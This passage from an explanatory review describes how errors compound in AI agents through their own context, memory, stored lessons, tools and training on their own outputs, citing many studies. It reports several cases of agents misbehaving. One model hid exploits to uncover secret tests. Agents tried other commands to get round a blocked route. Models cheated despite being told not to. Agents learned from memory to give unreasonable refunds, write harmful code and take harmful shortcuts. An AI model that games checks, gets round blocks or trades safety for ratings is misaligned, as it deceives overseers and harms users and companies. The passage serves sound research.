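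The proof also assumes that the agent works in the same world as the expert. If a tool has changed since the recordings, the agent can reach unfamiliar situations before it makes any mistake, and the guarantee no longer applies. Foster and colleagues expect learning from recordings to become unstable in practice, and consider the usual theoretical assumptions too coarse to explain when.

### Movements that can never match exactly

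A model that picks a word or presses a button can match an expert's choice exactly, but a robot that sets the angle of an arm will always be off at least slightly. Practically every run of the robot therefore contains a disagreement with the expert, so the argument about the first disagreement gives no useful limit.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that errors in tasks with continuous actions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If each step multiplied the error by 1.1, for example, an error of a hundredth of a millimetre would become about 14 centimetres after 100 steps.

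This can happen even with a stable machine, meaning one where the effect of a small push fades quickly whether the expert controls the machine or leaves it alone. The proof uses two such machines, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections steady one machine but would make the other unstable, and the recordings contain too little information for the learner to tell which machine it has. Doing nothing would be safe on both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. If the learner imitates well enough to do well on the recordings, its corrections will amplify errors on at least one of the machines, raising the gain from below 1 to above 1.

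Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a machine of this kind. An ordinary imitation learner strayed further and further from the expert. Acting randomly or not acting at all produced larger errors at first, but those errors didn't build up, and both strategies eventually did better than every policy learned from the expert.

The proof covers any method that learns only from an expert's recordings and produces a simple policy. "Simple" means that the action changes smoothly with the machine's current state, depends on nothing earlier, and that any random noise in it is the same in every state. The result may not hold for more complicated policies, or when the recordings happen to cover a wide enough range of situations. But if the machine is unstable when left alone, in some cases no method can avoid exponential growth in errors using the expert's ordinary recordings.

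Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, studied two common robotics practices that help limit these errors. In action chunking, a robot commits to several movements before it checks its position again. If the machine is stable without control and the chunks are long enough, small errors fade between checks, whereas constant adjustment might make them grow.

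The other method is to add small random disturbances to the expert's movements during recording. Like DAgger's recordings, these show how the expert recovers, but nobody has to judge the learner's mistakes afterwards. The method can work on a machine that is unstable when left alone, as long as the expert keeps it stable. For a simulated running robot, adding enough noise worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert. The learner seems to need examples of recovery, and repeatedly consulting the expert is one way to get them.

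### Language models that follow their own mistakes

During a task, a language model's context fills up with its own output, including any mistakes. The results of Foster and colleagues might suggest that long tasks pose little risk for such a model, because it picks from a fixed list of words and word pieces, and its basic training imitates human text with log loss. Sinha and colleagues tested whether mistakes in the context nevertheless cause new ones.

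Each model received a list of five-letter words, with a whole number between −99 and 99 for each word. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so a model could fail only by carrying out a step wrongly. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant error rate, it would have had to get about 4.5% of its steps wrong to fail that quickly.

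The researchers also scored each turn separately. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Each mistake therefore counted only once. This score fell as the task went on, so the model was making new mistakes more often.

The cause could have been the growing length of the context, which can make a model less accurate whatever the text contains, or the errors accumulating in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with prepared ones, some right and some wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. This repeats the previous section's test of cutting the loop, but with several levels of error instead of only a corrected run.

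Even when every earlier answer in the history was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The researchers call this further drop *self-conditioning*. They suspect that it happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a long series of wrong answers is likely to be followed by another.

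Larger models coped better with long tasks but not with earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but still got worse as the researchers added mistakes to it. A bigger model may make its first mistake later but be no better at avoiding further mistakes after that.

Using reasoning models, which reason at length in private before they answer, made a much larger difference. With reasoning on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all right. Asking an ordinary model to work step by step did not have this effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained reasoning models to get the task right instead of continuing the text in front of them. They also suggest that the models may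 treat each turn more independently because they don't have access to their reasoning from earlier turns.

Gemma3-12B also kept going for longer when the researchers left only the most recent turns in its context, and keeping fewer turns helped more. But this task is unusually well suited to a short context, because a model needs only the latest total and the next word. In a real task, dropping the early turns may remove the user's request.

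Asking models to check their own totals worked less well. It improved the Gemma3 models' accuracy in the early turns, but the extra text used up their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Self-conditioning is harder to measure in realistic work, where people may disagree about whether a given step was right. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimated that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of tasks for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a set of household tasks in text). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages are rough, since such a run could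 also fail because the agent had no better plan from the start.

### One wrong draft

Reasoning offers less protection when the mistake is a complete wrong solution to the same problem. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. Each model first attempted the problems from scratch. It then tried them again with one or two incorrect solutions in its context and an instruction to verify each one before writing a new solution.

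The incorrect solutions were real attempts by some of the stronger open models. The researchers kept only problems on which those models had produced at least two right and two wrong answers, so the problems were difficult but not hopeless. They collected 16 answers per problem. These are some of the results for problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, as percentages of correct answers:

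| Model | 2024, no draft | 2024, one wrong draft | 2024, two wrong drafts | 2025, no draft | 2025, one wrong draft | 2025, two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

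A wrong draft affects the strongest models less, but it can still lower their scores. On the 2024 problems, one wrong draft cut GPT-OSS-20B's score from 51.9% to 17.5%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. That set has only ten problems, though, and GPT-5's small drop amounts to one answer out of 160. On the 13 problems from 2025, a wrong draft lowered GPT-5's score by almost 6 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by almost 4.

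Newer models have since replaced both. They may well do better, because the effect was already much smaller in GPT-5 than in the open models. Problems they solve nearly every time would be a poor test of this, because a wrong draft probably has the most influence on problems the model might have gotten wrong anyway.

Cheng and colleagues studied what the models were taking from the drafts using the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Any attempt can be drawn as a tree of operations, so the researchers could count how many changes would turn one attempt into another. Answers written after seeing a wrong draft were closer to that draft than answers written from scratch were. The models generally reused parts of the draft's structure rather than copying the whole attempt.

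Scores still fell on most of the tests when the prompt clearly warned the model that the draft was wrong. Models that found the error themselves didn't always recover either. When GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged an AIME 2024 draft to be wrong, it solved the problem only 28.5% of the time, compared with 51.9% from scratch. The comparison is imperfect because those runs may have involved a different mix of problems. The Nemotron models recovered much better after rejecting a draft, and sometimes did better than they had from scratch.

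These experiments show that giving a model one mistake makes another more likely. In a further test, GPT-OSS-20B answered a problem, then repeatedly received its own latest answer as the draft for its next attempt. Its accuracy gradually fell. When the model instead produced separate answers without seeing the earlier ones, and the researchers took the most common answer, accuracy rose with the number of attempts.

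The researchers also tried two ways of cleaning up the context. In one, the model revised the wrong draft before using it. In the other, which filtered the draft, the model wrote a general strategy from scratch and then kept only the parts of the draft that seemed correct and useful. On a set of university-level science questions, GPT-OSS-20B scored 47.0% from scratch and 16.9% with a wrong draft. Revising the draft raised this to 33.3%, and filtering it raised it to 43.7%. But revising worked better than filtering on problems from another mathematics competition, and neither method was consistently better. Both at least double the computing needed to produce an answer.

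Finally, they trained GPT-OSS-20B to start from scratch whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. Its score when given a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on the AIME 2024 problems, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on the 2025 problems. It also became worse at using correct drafts. An agent has to build on its earlier work most of the time, so training it to distrust that work could easily do more harm than good.

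These results seem to conflict with those of Sinha and colleagues, whose reasoning models were unaffected by a history full of mistakes. The difference may be due to the kind of mistake. A wrong running total is only a number, and the model can work out the next step without following any argument. But a wrong solution to a hard problem gives the model plausible reasoning to follow when it has no good reasoning of its own. Agents produce both kinds of text, but their failed plans and half-finished code are more like wrong solutions.

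### Revising towards a score

An agent can also do damage by getting better at whatever its feedback measures. It tries something, sees a score, revises its work and tries again, without any change to its weights. If the score leaves out something the user cares about, each revision can raise the score while doing more damage, a problem called *in-context reward hacking*.

Suppose the owner of the bread shop asks the agent to reduce waste and sends it a weekly report on how many loaves went stale. Demand is again either 80 or 120 loaves a day. The agent starts with an order of 100 loaves a day, and the shop throws away an average of 10. When the agent cuts the order to 90, waste falls to 5, and when it cuts the order to 80, waste falls to zero. Meanwhile, the average number of customers who leave without a loaf rises from 10 a day to 15 and then to 20.

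Each report is accurate, and the agent may even estimate demand perfectly. In the earlier spiral, the agent ordered too little because sold-out shelves hid some of the demand. Here it orders too little because ordering less raises its score, so better sales data wouldn't stop it. This is misalignment, and the loop makes it worse because each cut that raises the score adds evidence to the agent's context that cutting works.

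Much of the later evidence on reward hacking concerns cheating on tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews recent cases, a few of which involve feedback during a task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. These submissions were meant to show the agent how well its work was going. In another case, Alibaba's Qwen developers blocked certain commands that gave access to the code-sharing site GitHub, and the agents tried other commands to get round the block. Rogero concludes that agents often escalate when someone closes off an easy way to cheat.

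Telling models not to cheat has had limited effect. In a 2025 METR test, a model cheated in 80% of its attempts at a task. It still cheated in 80% of attempts when the instructions included "Please do not cheat", and in 95% when they asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. The studies that Rogero reviews have mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often, but these models tend to cheat in more sophisticated ways.

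These cases show that agents exploit their feedback, but most of the figures measure only how often agents cheat, not how much each revision contributes to the next. To measure that, a tester could let one agent make ten attempts with all its earlier scores in view, have a second agent start fresh on each of ten attempts, and compare their scores and side effects.

### Conversations that settle down

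Errors within a task don't always grow. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far language models stray from their instructions over a conversation and found that the distance usually levels off. They compared each model's next-word predictions with those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model given the same goal and conversation. They measured the difference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical and rises as they move apart.

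In one test, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone. Over eight turns, it received more and more requests that conflicted with these instructions, such as requests to sound conversational or add a personal anecdote. In another test, models played customers with fixed goals in simulated conversations with a shop or an airline. In both tests, the divergence rose and fell without sustained growth.

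Dongre and colleagues then estimated how the change from one turn to the next depended on the current divergence D:

change in D = a + b × D

Adding D to both sides turns this into the loop-gain rule, with a gain of 1 + b and a fresh error of a. In the rewriting test, the gain is about −0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and −0.43 for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Both are far below the level at which an error would grow.

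The researchers interpret a negative b as a force that pulls the model back towards its instructions. But b would also be about −1 if the divergence in each turn varied randomly around a fixed average, independently of other turns. The 70B model's result looks just like this. It is good evidence against amplification over eight turns, but it is better described as the model repeating a similar level of divergence than as recovering from it.

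A steady level can still be a poor one. In the shop and airline conversations, another model scored how well each simulated customer kept to its goal and character, and the averages were between 2.7 and 2.9 out of 5. Reminding the models of their goal at the fourth and seventh turns raised the averages to between 3.3 and 3.4 and reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12%. In the rewriting test, reminders lowered the 8B model's estimated steady level from 20.4 to 17.6, but the 70B model's rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7.

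These conversations lasted only eight turns, compared with the 100 that Sinha and colleagues studied, so a slow decline could easily have gone unnoticed. The difference in tasks probably matters too. Each turn of the rewriting test called for a new version of the same passage, so a poor version didn't have to affect the next one, and the original instructions were still in the context. An agent building a workbook or a program has to use what it made earlier. A reminder of its goal doesn't remove its earlier mistakes, so it can still build on them. A fresh context does remove them, unless the agent has already saved them in its notes or files.

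## How memory, instructions and tools carry errors forward

Agents with stored memory record much of what they do because the records help with similar work later. A mistake in those records can keep affecting new tasks long after the original task has ended.

### One cycle of stored experience

Consider an agent that answers doctors' questions about hospital records by writing short programs to search them. Its memory is a list of past cases, each consisting of a question and the program the agent wrote for it. The agent handles a new question in four steps:

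1. It compares the question with the stored ones and retrieves the few most similar cases.
2. It puts those cases in its context as examples and writes a program along the same lines.
3. It runs the program and gives the doctor the result.
4. It saves the new question and program as another case, which it may retrieve later.

Suppose a doctor asks how many patients took a certain drug last year, and the agent's program counts prescriptions instead of patients. The program runs without an error and gives a plausible number, so the agent saves the case in memory. When someone asks the same question about a second drug, the agent retrieves this case as the closest match and probably counts prescriptions again. If it does, memory will hold two faulty cases, and the agent will likely retrieve both when asked about a third drug.

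Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, ran this cycle with three agents that used GPT-4o-mini, a small model. EHRAgent answers questions about hospital records, as in the example, and retrieves four cases at a time. AgentDriver plans a car's path for the next few seconds and retrieves one case. The CIC-IoT Agent identifies the type of attack from measurements of network traffic and retrieves three cases. Each agent started with 100 to 180 cases and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks.

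The researchers compared four rules for what to save. An agent could save nothing new, save everything, save whatever a language model judged to be good, or save only correct results. They describe the strictest rule as human evaluation, but no people took part. They simulated a careful person by checking each result against the known answer, or, for driving, by checking that the planned path was close enough to the real one. These are the percentages of tasks that the agents got right:

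| What the agent saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| What a model judged good | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Only correct results | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

On hospital records, saving everything gave the agent 24 times as many cases as it started with and made it less accurate, while saving only correct results more than doubled its accuracy. The quality of the cases mattered more than their number. In the driving tasks, the model judge kept 1,161 cases and the strict rule kept 1,178, but the agent succeeded far more often with the strict rule's correct cases. The choice of rule made little difference to the network agent, so errors in its memory seem to have only weakly affected its next answer.

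Even a crude filter can help. For hospital records, the filter was only the agent's own signal that it had finished the task, but using it raised accuracy to 31.4%.

Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to what they call *experience-following*, meaning that the more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's answer resembles the stored answer. The agent therefore tends to reuse harmful, faulty answers as well as useful, correct ones. Experience-following may also raise the loop gain as the agent's memory fills, because the agent finds closer matches and copies them more faithfully.

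To measure the effect of the agent's own errors, the researchers ran the driving agent without the feedback loop. It retrieved the same cases for each task, but each case contained the correct path instead of the one the agent had planned. The agent did worse with its own paths almost immediately, and the gap widened over time if it had saved everything or relied on the model judge. The loop therefore amplified errors, but they would not necessarily have grown without limit. Memory began with only correct cases, so any gain above zero would widen the gap for a while as the agent's own cases replaced them.

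When the agent saved only good paths, the gap narrowed instead. After about 2,000 tasks, the agent did slightly better with its own paths than with the correct ones.

### Deleting cases and changing tasks

An agent can also delete cases that have led to poor results. In one version, Xiong and colleagues removed a case if the agent had retrieved it several times and the results had been poor on average. When they used known answers to judge the results, deletion raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. When they used the model judge, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. A weak judge can let faulty cases into memory and later delete good ones.

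Deleting cases that the agent rarely retrieved was safer because it required no judgement of their quality. It shrank the strictly filtered hospital memory from 1,012 cases to 302 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 39.0%.

To test what happens when tasks drift, the researchers then sorted the hospital and driving tasks into three groups of similar ones and gave the agents one group at a time. With strict filtering, the agents performed about as well as they had on the same tasks in their original order, and one version of the driving agent did better. On hospital records, it helped to delete rarely used cases as well as unsuccessful ones.

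This result is encouraging, but the test used an easy kind of drift. The mix of tasks changed while the right answer to each task stayed the same, so a case that was correct when the agent saved it was still correct later. In concept drift, the right answers themselves change, and memory fills up with cases that used to be correct. The filter also had the correct answer to every task, before and after the change. An agent in an ordinary office has to rely on a person or model that may not have detected any change.

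### Rules that come back after deletion

Many agents store general lessons as well as individual cases. For example, an online shopping agent might note that it should always sort results by price. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent can relearn a faulty lesson of this kind from its own records. The agent follows the rule, so its records fill up with tasks in which it sorted by price. When it later reviews those records for lessons, it may again conclude that it should sort by price. Deleting the original rule doesn't prevent this, because the records and any rules drawn from them remain.

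They call this *error reproduction* and break one round of it into three probabilities:

- q is the chance that the agent draws a new lesson from records that a faulty rule may have influenced.
- α is the chance that the new lesson is then faulty too.
- η is the chance that this faulty lesson enters memory.

The chance that all three happen is q × α × η. If these probabilities were 50%, 40% and 50%, a review would add a faulty lesson in this way 10% of the time. Better maintenance can lower any of them. The formula covers only a single review, and Wang and colleagues stress that α is not a growth rate. Faulty rules would multiply only if each one led to more than one new faulty rule before it disappeared.

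To test whether storing rules does harm, they had agents write guidance for each task from the records of earlier ones. The agents either discarded the guidance afterwards or kept it for later tasks. These are the success rates on new tasks after ten rounds of learning:

| Model | Tasks | Guidance kept | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 26.7% | 54.7% |
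| Llama-4-Scout | Online shopping (WebShop) | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Keeping the guidance was worse every time, though only slightly for the Qwen model. Some of the harm could come from agents reusing an old rule where it didn't fit rather than from new faulty rules, and the comparison can't separate these causes. Discarding the guidance doesn't fully break the feedback loop, because the guidance has already shaped the records.

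How much a stored error matters also depends on what else is in memory. *MemDoctor* (2026) inserted errors into an agent's memory of a long conversation, and 80% of the wrong values were still there when the conversation ended. The wrong values raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. The increase was only 10 points when other records or saved images still supported the right answer, compared with 68 points when nothing else did. Keeping several independent records of a fact therefore seems to weaken the loop considerably.

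An error in a conversation can also return when a user bases the next question on a wrong answer. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) separates this route from memory and finds that memory usually carries more of the error. Repairing memory was more effective than repairing the questions, and repairing both almost eliminated the remaining error.

### How repeated summarising changes a fact

Records take up space, so many agents summarise them, and later summarise the summaries. Suppose the bread-ordering agent writes, "The office across the road held a party on Saturday, and the bread sold out by noon." A first summary might be "Office parties can make bread sell out on Saturdays." The next might be "Bread often sells out on Saturdays," and the one after that "Order extra bread on Saturdays." Each is a fair summary of the line before, but the last no longer follows from the original note.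 If the agent has deleted that note, it can't detect the mistake.

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) call this *semantic drift* in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*. It is a form of self-caused drift, since the agent's input changes even if nothing happens in the shop.

The distortion can begin with the first note. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 notes that two memory systems had written about long conversations. Between 17% and 21% were still unsupported after a wider search of the earlier conversation. A note can be wrong even when each fact in it is true. If a user has moved to Boston and has a new job, a note that the user moved *because of* the job adds a cause that the user may never have mentioned. A note can also record a plan as something that has already happened.

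When another model checked the notes before they were saved, it still approved between 59% and 89% of the unsupported ones, depending on the model and method. Giving the checker more details to verify could also make it reject more valid notes, even when all the details were true.

Once a false claim is in a summary, the next summary may copy it. *KEEPER* (2026) distinguishes claims that survive each rewriting from claims that return after a correction, which suggests that correcting a summary once may not be enough. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of summaries if the agent discards the originals, because a stored mistake also affects which records the agent retrieves for its next summary. It predicts that errors will stay roughly level if the agent keeps the originals and can go back to them.

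Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested repeated rewriting with ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to the same puzzles, updating them after each one. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6% of the puzzles with the lessons in its context. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

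The fall from 100% may overstate the damage, because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model happened to solve. A more cautious estimate comes from a repeat with ten runs on 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least some of the time. Its average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of lessons and 38.5% after ten rounds.

The puzzles never changed and the solutions were correct, so the errors must have entered when the model wrote or rewrote its lessons. Zhang and colleagues found that it sometimes merged lessons from different kinds of puzzle. In other tests, lessons lost the conditions under which they applied, as the note about Saturdays did. This problem differs from ordinary forgetting, in which learning a new task makes a model worse at an old one.

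They then restricted what the model could see or do during each update, which cuts the loop in stages:

| What the model could do during an update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

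When the model could only add lessons, hiding the old ones raised accuracy by 20 points. Seeing old lessons while writing new ones must therefore have made the new ones worse, which is amplification. Accuracy was still 6.6 points lower than with raw records, and that gap is closer to a measure of the new error that summarising introduces. Zhang and colleagues consider rewriting old lessons the most damaging single step, but banning it alone raised accuracy by only 6.8 points.

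More capable models had the same problem. When a coding agent could manage its own memory freely for 400 steps, accuracy with GPT-5.5 rose from 78% to 80%, then fell to 68%. With Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still better than having no memory. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. Stopping updates to the agent's lessons at the right moment would have helped in every case, but identifying that moment would require outside tests.

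### Memories that teach a shortcut

Stored lessons can also make an agent refuse fewer harmful requests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that used Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent completed three rounds of ordinary software repairs and wrote down the strategies that had worked. The researchers then sent it requests for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of them without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share that counted as successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

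Shao and colleagues suspect that the agent relied on its past experience without thinking critically about the new request. That seems plausible, since a strategy for repairing software is unlikely to include advice on when to refuse. But they compared these strategies with no memory, so some of the effect could come from the extra text in the context. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9%.

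They also looked for shortcuts, actions that had earned good ratings in the past but were wrong for the present user. They wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of earlier actions and ratings followed by a new request. In a medical case, past patients had responded well to reassurance, and the agent advised a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took a harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases when given the history, and in none without it.

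The researchers wrote these memories by hand, so the figure measures how readily a model follows a misleading history, not how often an agent would produce one itself. The second rate could be far lower. The experiment also has no feedback loop, since nothing the agent did entered its memory.

In a second experiment, a customer service agent dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds and stored its experiences. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it on ten requests. It behaved steadily until between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. At round 60 its safety collapsed. Its logs showed that it had begun to connect refunds with high ratings.

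This is misalignment through a proxy, as in the earlier email example, because the agent could get high ratings by giving away the company's money. Each new refund could then earn another high rating and make the lesson look more reliable. The change was sudden, whereas the same study found that safety declined gradually when models trained on their own outputs. But the detailed account covers one run with one model, and with only ten test requests, a single answer changes the result by 10 percentage points.

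*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, found that agents using newer models still learned harmful shortcuts from memory and reused unsafe tools. It describes the protection that safety reminders gave as superficial.

### Tools and workflows that outlive their purpose

An agent that writes a useful program can save it as a tool and reuse it later. Shao and colleagues tested how safe this is with 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder. The second called for the same tool in a situation where security mattered, such as unpacking an archive that might have been designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in the second task 65.5% of the time on average.

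In a little over half of these failures, the tool had a weakness. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent skipped a necessary check when using it. Inspecting each tool when the agent creates it would therefore miss almost half of the failures.

In another example, an agent built a tool to remove a fixed list of personal details, including names and phone numbers, from customer data. It later ran medical data through the unchanged tool, which left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. Reusing the tool repeats the error, but would amplify it only if the agent's next tools copied the flaw and added to it.

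Agents also adopt tools from the internet. When researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects, the most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of the projects. Telling that model to assess each project's safety first raised its refusal rate to 69.0%.

A change to an agent's workflow can do harm even when each part looks safe. Shao and colleagues let a program improve a workflow for coding tasks, and it settled on writing three separate drafts and choosing the best. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the selection step tended to pick the most detailed draft, and a refusal contains little detail. If each draft independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the workflow refused only when all three were refusals, it would refuse 0.363³, or 4.8%, of the time, which is close to the observed rate. Real drafts are not fully independent, but the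 calculation shows how large the effect can be without any feedback from one task to the next.

### One set of instructions for changing tasks

Standing instructions apply to every task, so a lesson added to them can easily affect tasks it doesn't fit. Chen and colleagues tested this on four streams of tasks, including the complete and incomplete requests described earlier. They compared two methods that can rewrite instructions, GEPA and Meta-Harness (which can also edit code), with ReasoningBank, which leaves the instructions unchanged and retrieves only the most similar stored lesson.

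Each stream gave the agent 50 tasks of one kind, then 50 of another, without announcing the change. One stream switched between databases, one between complete and incomplete requests, and one between entirely different environments. The fourth combined these changes. By the end, the agents had improved by an average of 3.7 percentage points with GEPA, 2.5 with ReasoningBank and 1.4 with Meta-Harness. On the stream that switched databases, however, GEPA and Meta-Harness left the agent slightly worse.

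Some of the damage came before the agent encountered a new kind of task. After two blocks of database questions, GEPA had filled the instructions with orders to explore and test before answering. These orders lowered success on incomplete requests by 6.8 points, because the agent searched for missing details when it should have asked the user.

Overwriting also caused damage. While the agent answered questions about a Formula 1 database, GEPA's rules raised its accuracy on them by 7.5 points. After blocks of questions about two other databases, those rules made up only 40% of the instructions, and accuracy on Formula 1 questions was 2 points below where it had started.

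ReasoningBank avoided overwriting, but it confused tasks that looked alike. Complete and incomplete requests use nearly the same words, so by the end of that stream, it retrieved a lesson from complete requests for 52% of the incomplete ones. The improvement on incomplete requests shrank from 12.5 points to 4.5. No similarity threshold could have separated the two kinds, because requests of different kinds resembled each other as closely as requests of the same kind.

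Most of this looks like loss rather than amplification. After every training task, the agents received an accurate report of whether they had succeeded, so a bad rule could not produce false evidence that it worked. The clearest declines also followed a change of task, but in the puzzle experiment lessons deteriorated even when the puzzles stayed the same. Ruling out any amplification would require a run with the feedback loop cut.

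Drift was only one cause of the damage. When Chen and colleagues mixed the four kinds of task from the combined stream instead of presenting them in blocks, GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, because the different tasks were competing for space in the same instructions.

An agent that judges its own success is at greater risk. Suppose it has lost the rule about asking for missing details and starts to guess them. If it counts each completed request as a success, it will record even wrong guesses as successes, and when it next reviews its records, it will find another reason not to ask.

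## How training on a model's own outputs enlarges a small bias

If developers train a model on an agent's past work, a bad habit in that work can also enter the weights, where nobody can find it by reading. This training usually runs in a cycle. A model produces many outputs, some are selected by a reward, a filter or a user, and the next model trains on those and then produces the outputs for the following round. Cursor trains Composer in roughly this way.

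### How a slight preference compounds

Image generators offer a simple example. Midjourney makes four pictures for each request, the user picks one to enlarge, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, which developers can use for training. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when a model trains on such choices again and again. If each choice is among a very large number of outputs, one round changes the probability p(x) of an output x to

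p(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over all outputs)

where r(x) is a score for how much the selector likes x. The odds of a favoured trait therefore grow by the same factor in every round.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a certain figure of speech, and those answers are 20% more likely to pass selection than the rest. If p is the share of answers that contain it before selection, the share afterward is 1.2p/(1 + 0.2p). The first round raises the share from 1% to about 1.2%, a change too small for anyone to notice. But each later round applies the same 20% advantage to a higher share, and after 40 rounds, 94% of answers contain the figure of speech.

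Outside data slow this down. Suppose a share s of the training data comes from the model, and the rest comes from people, who use the figure of speech in 1% of their answers. The new share is then

(1 − s) × 1% + s × 1.2p/(1 + 0.2p)

While the figure of speech is rare, the loop gain is about 1.2 × s. These are the percentages of answers that contain it:

| Share of training data from the model | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 40 rounds | Eventually |
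|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.9 | 27.9 | 93.7 | 100 |
| 90% | 3.5 | 8.1 | 23.9 | 41.3 |
| 80% | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The gain passes 1 when the model supplies about 83% of the data. This is why the final figure is ten times as high at 90% as at 80%, even though the two figures are similar after ten rounds.

A stronger preference lowers that threshold. When a user picks one of K outputs, a trait's share can grow at most K-fold in a round. With four pictures to choose from, the gain is guaranteed to stay below 1 only if the model supplies less than a quarter of the data. Ferbach and colleagues prove that under this condition the model never moves more than a fixed distance from the outside data.

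Another experiment tested selection on small pictures in ten classes, such as planes and ships. In each round a model generated 50,000 pictures, and a selection process kept 2,500, favouring those that a separate classifier was most confident about. The selection was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes grew more and more uneven. When real pictures made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed about equally common. The classifier's average confidence still rose before levelling off, so the real pictures preserved variety without cancelling the benefit of selection.

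Selection is often the purpose of training. Ferbach and colleagues show that, with very many outputs to choose from, t rounds of selection are equivalent to a standard method of training on human preferences. That method penalises moving away from the original model, and here the penalty is proportional to 1/t, so it weakens with each round. The problem is that selection also reinforces anything else the selector happens to favour.

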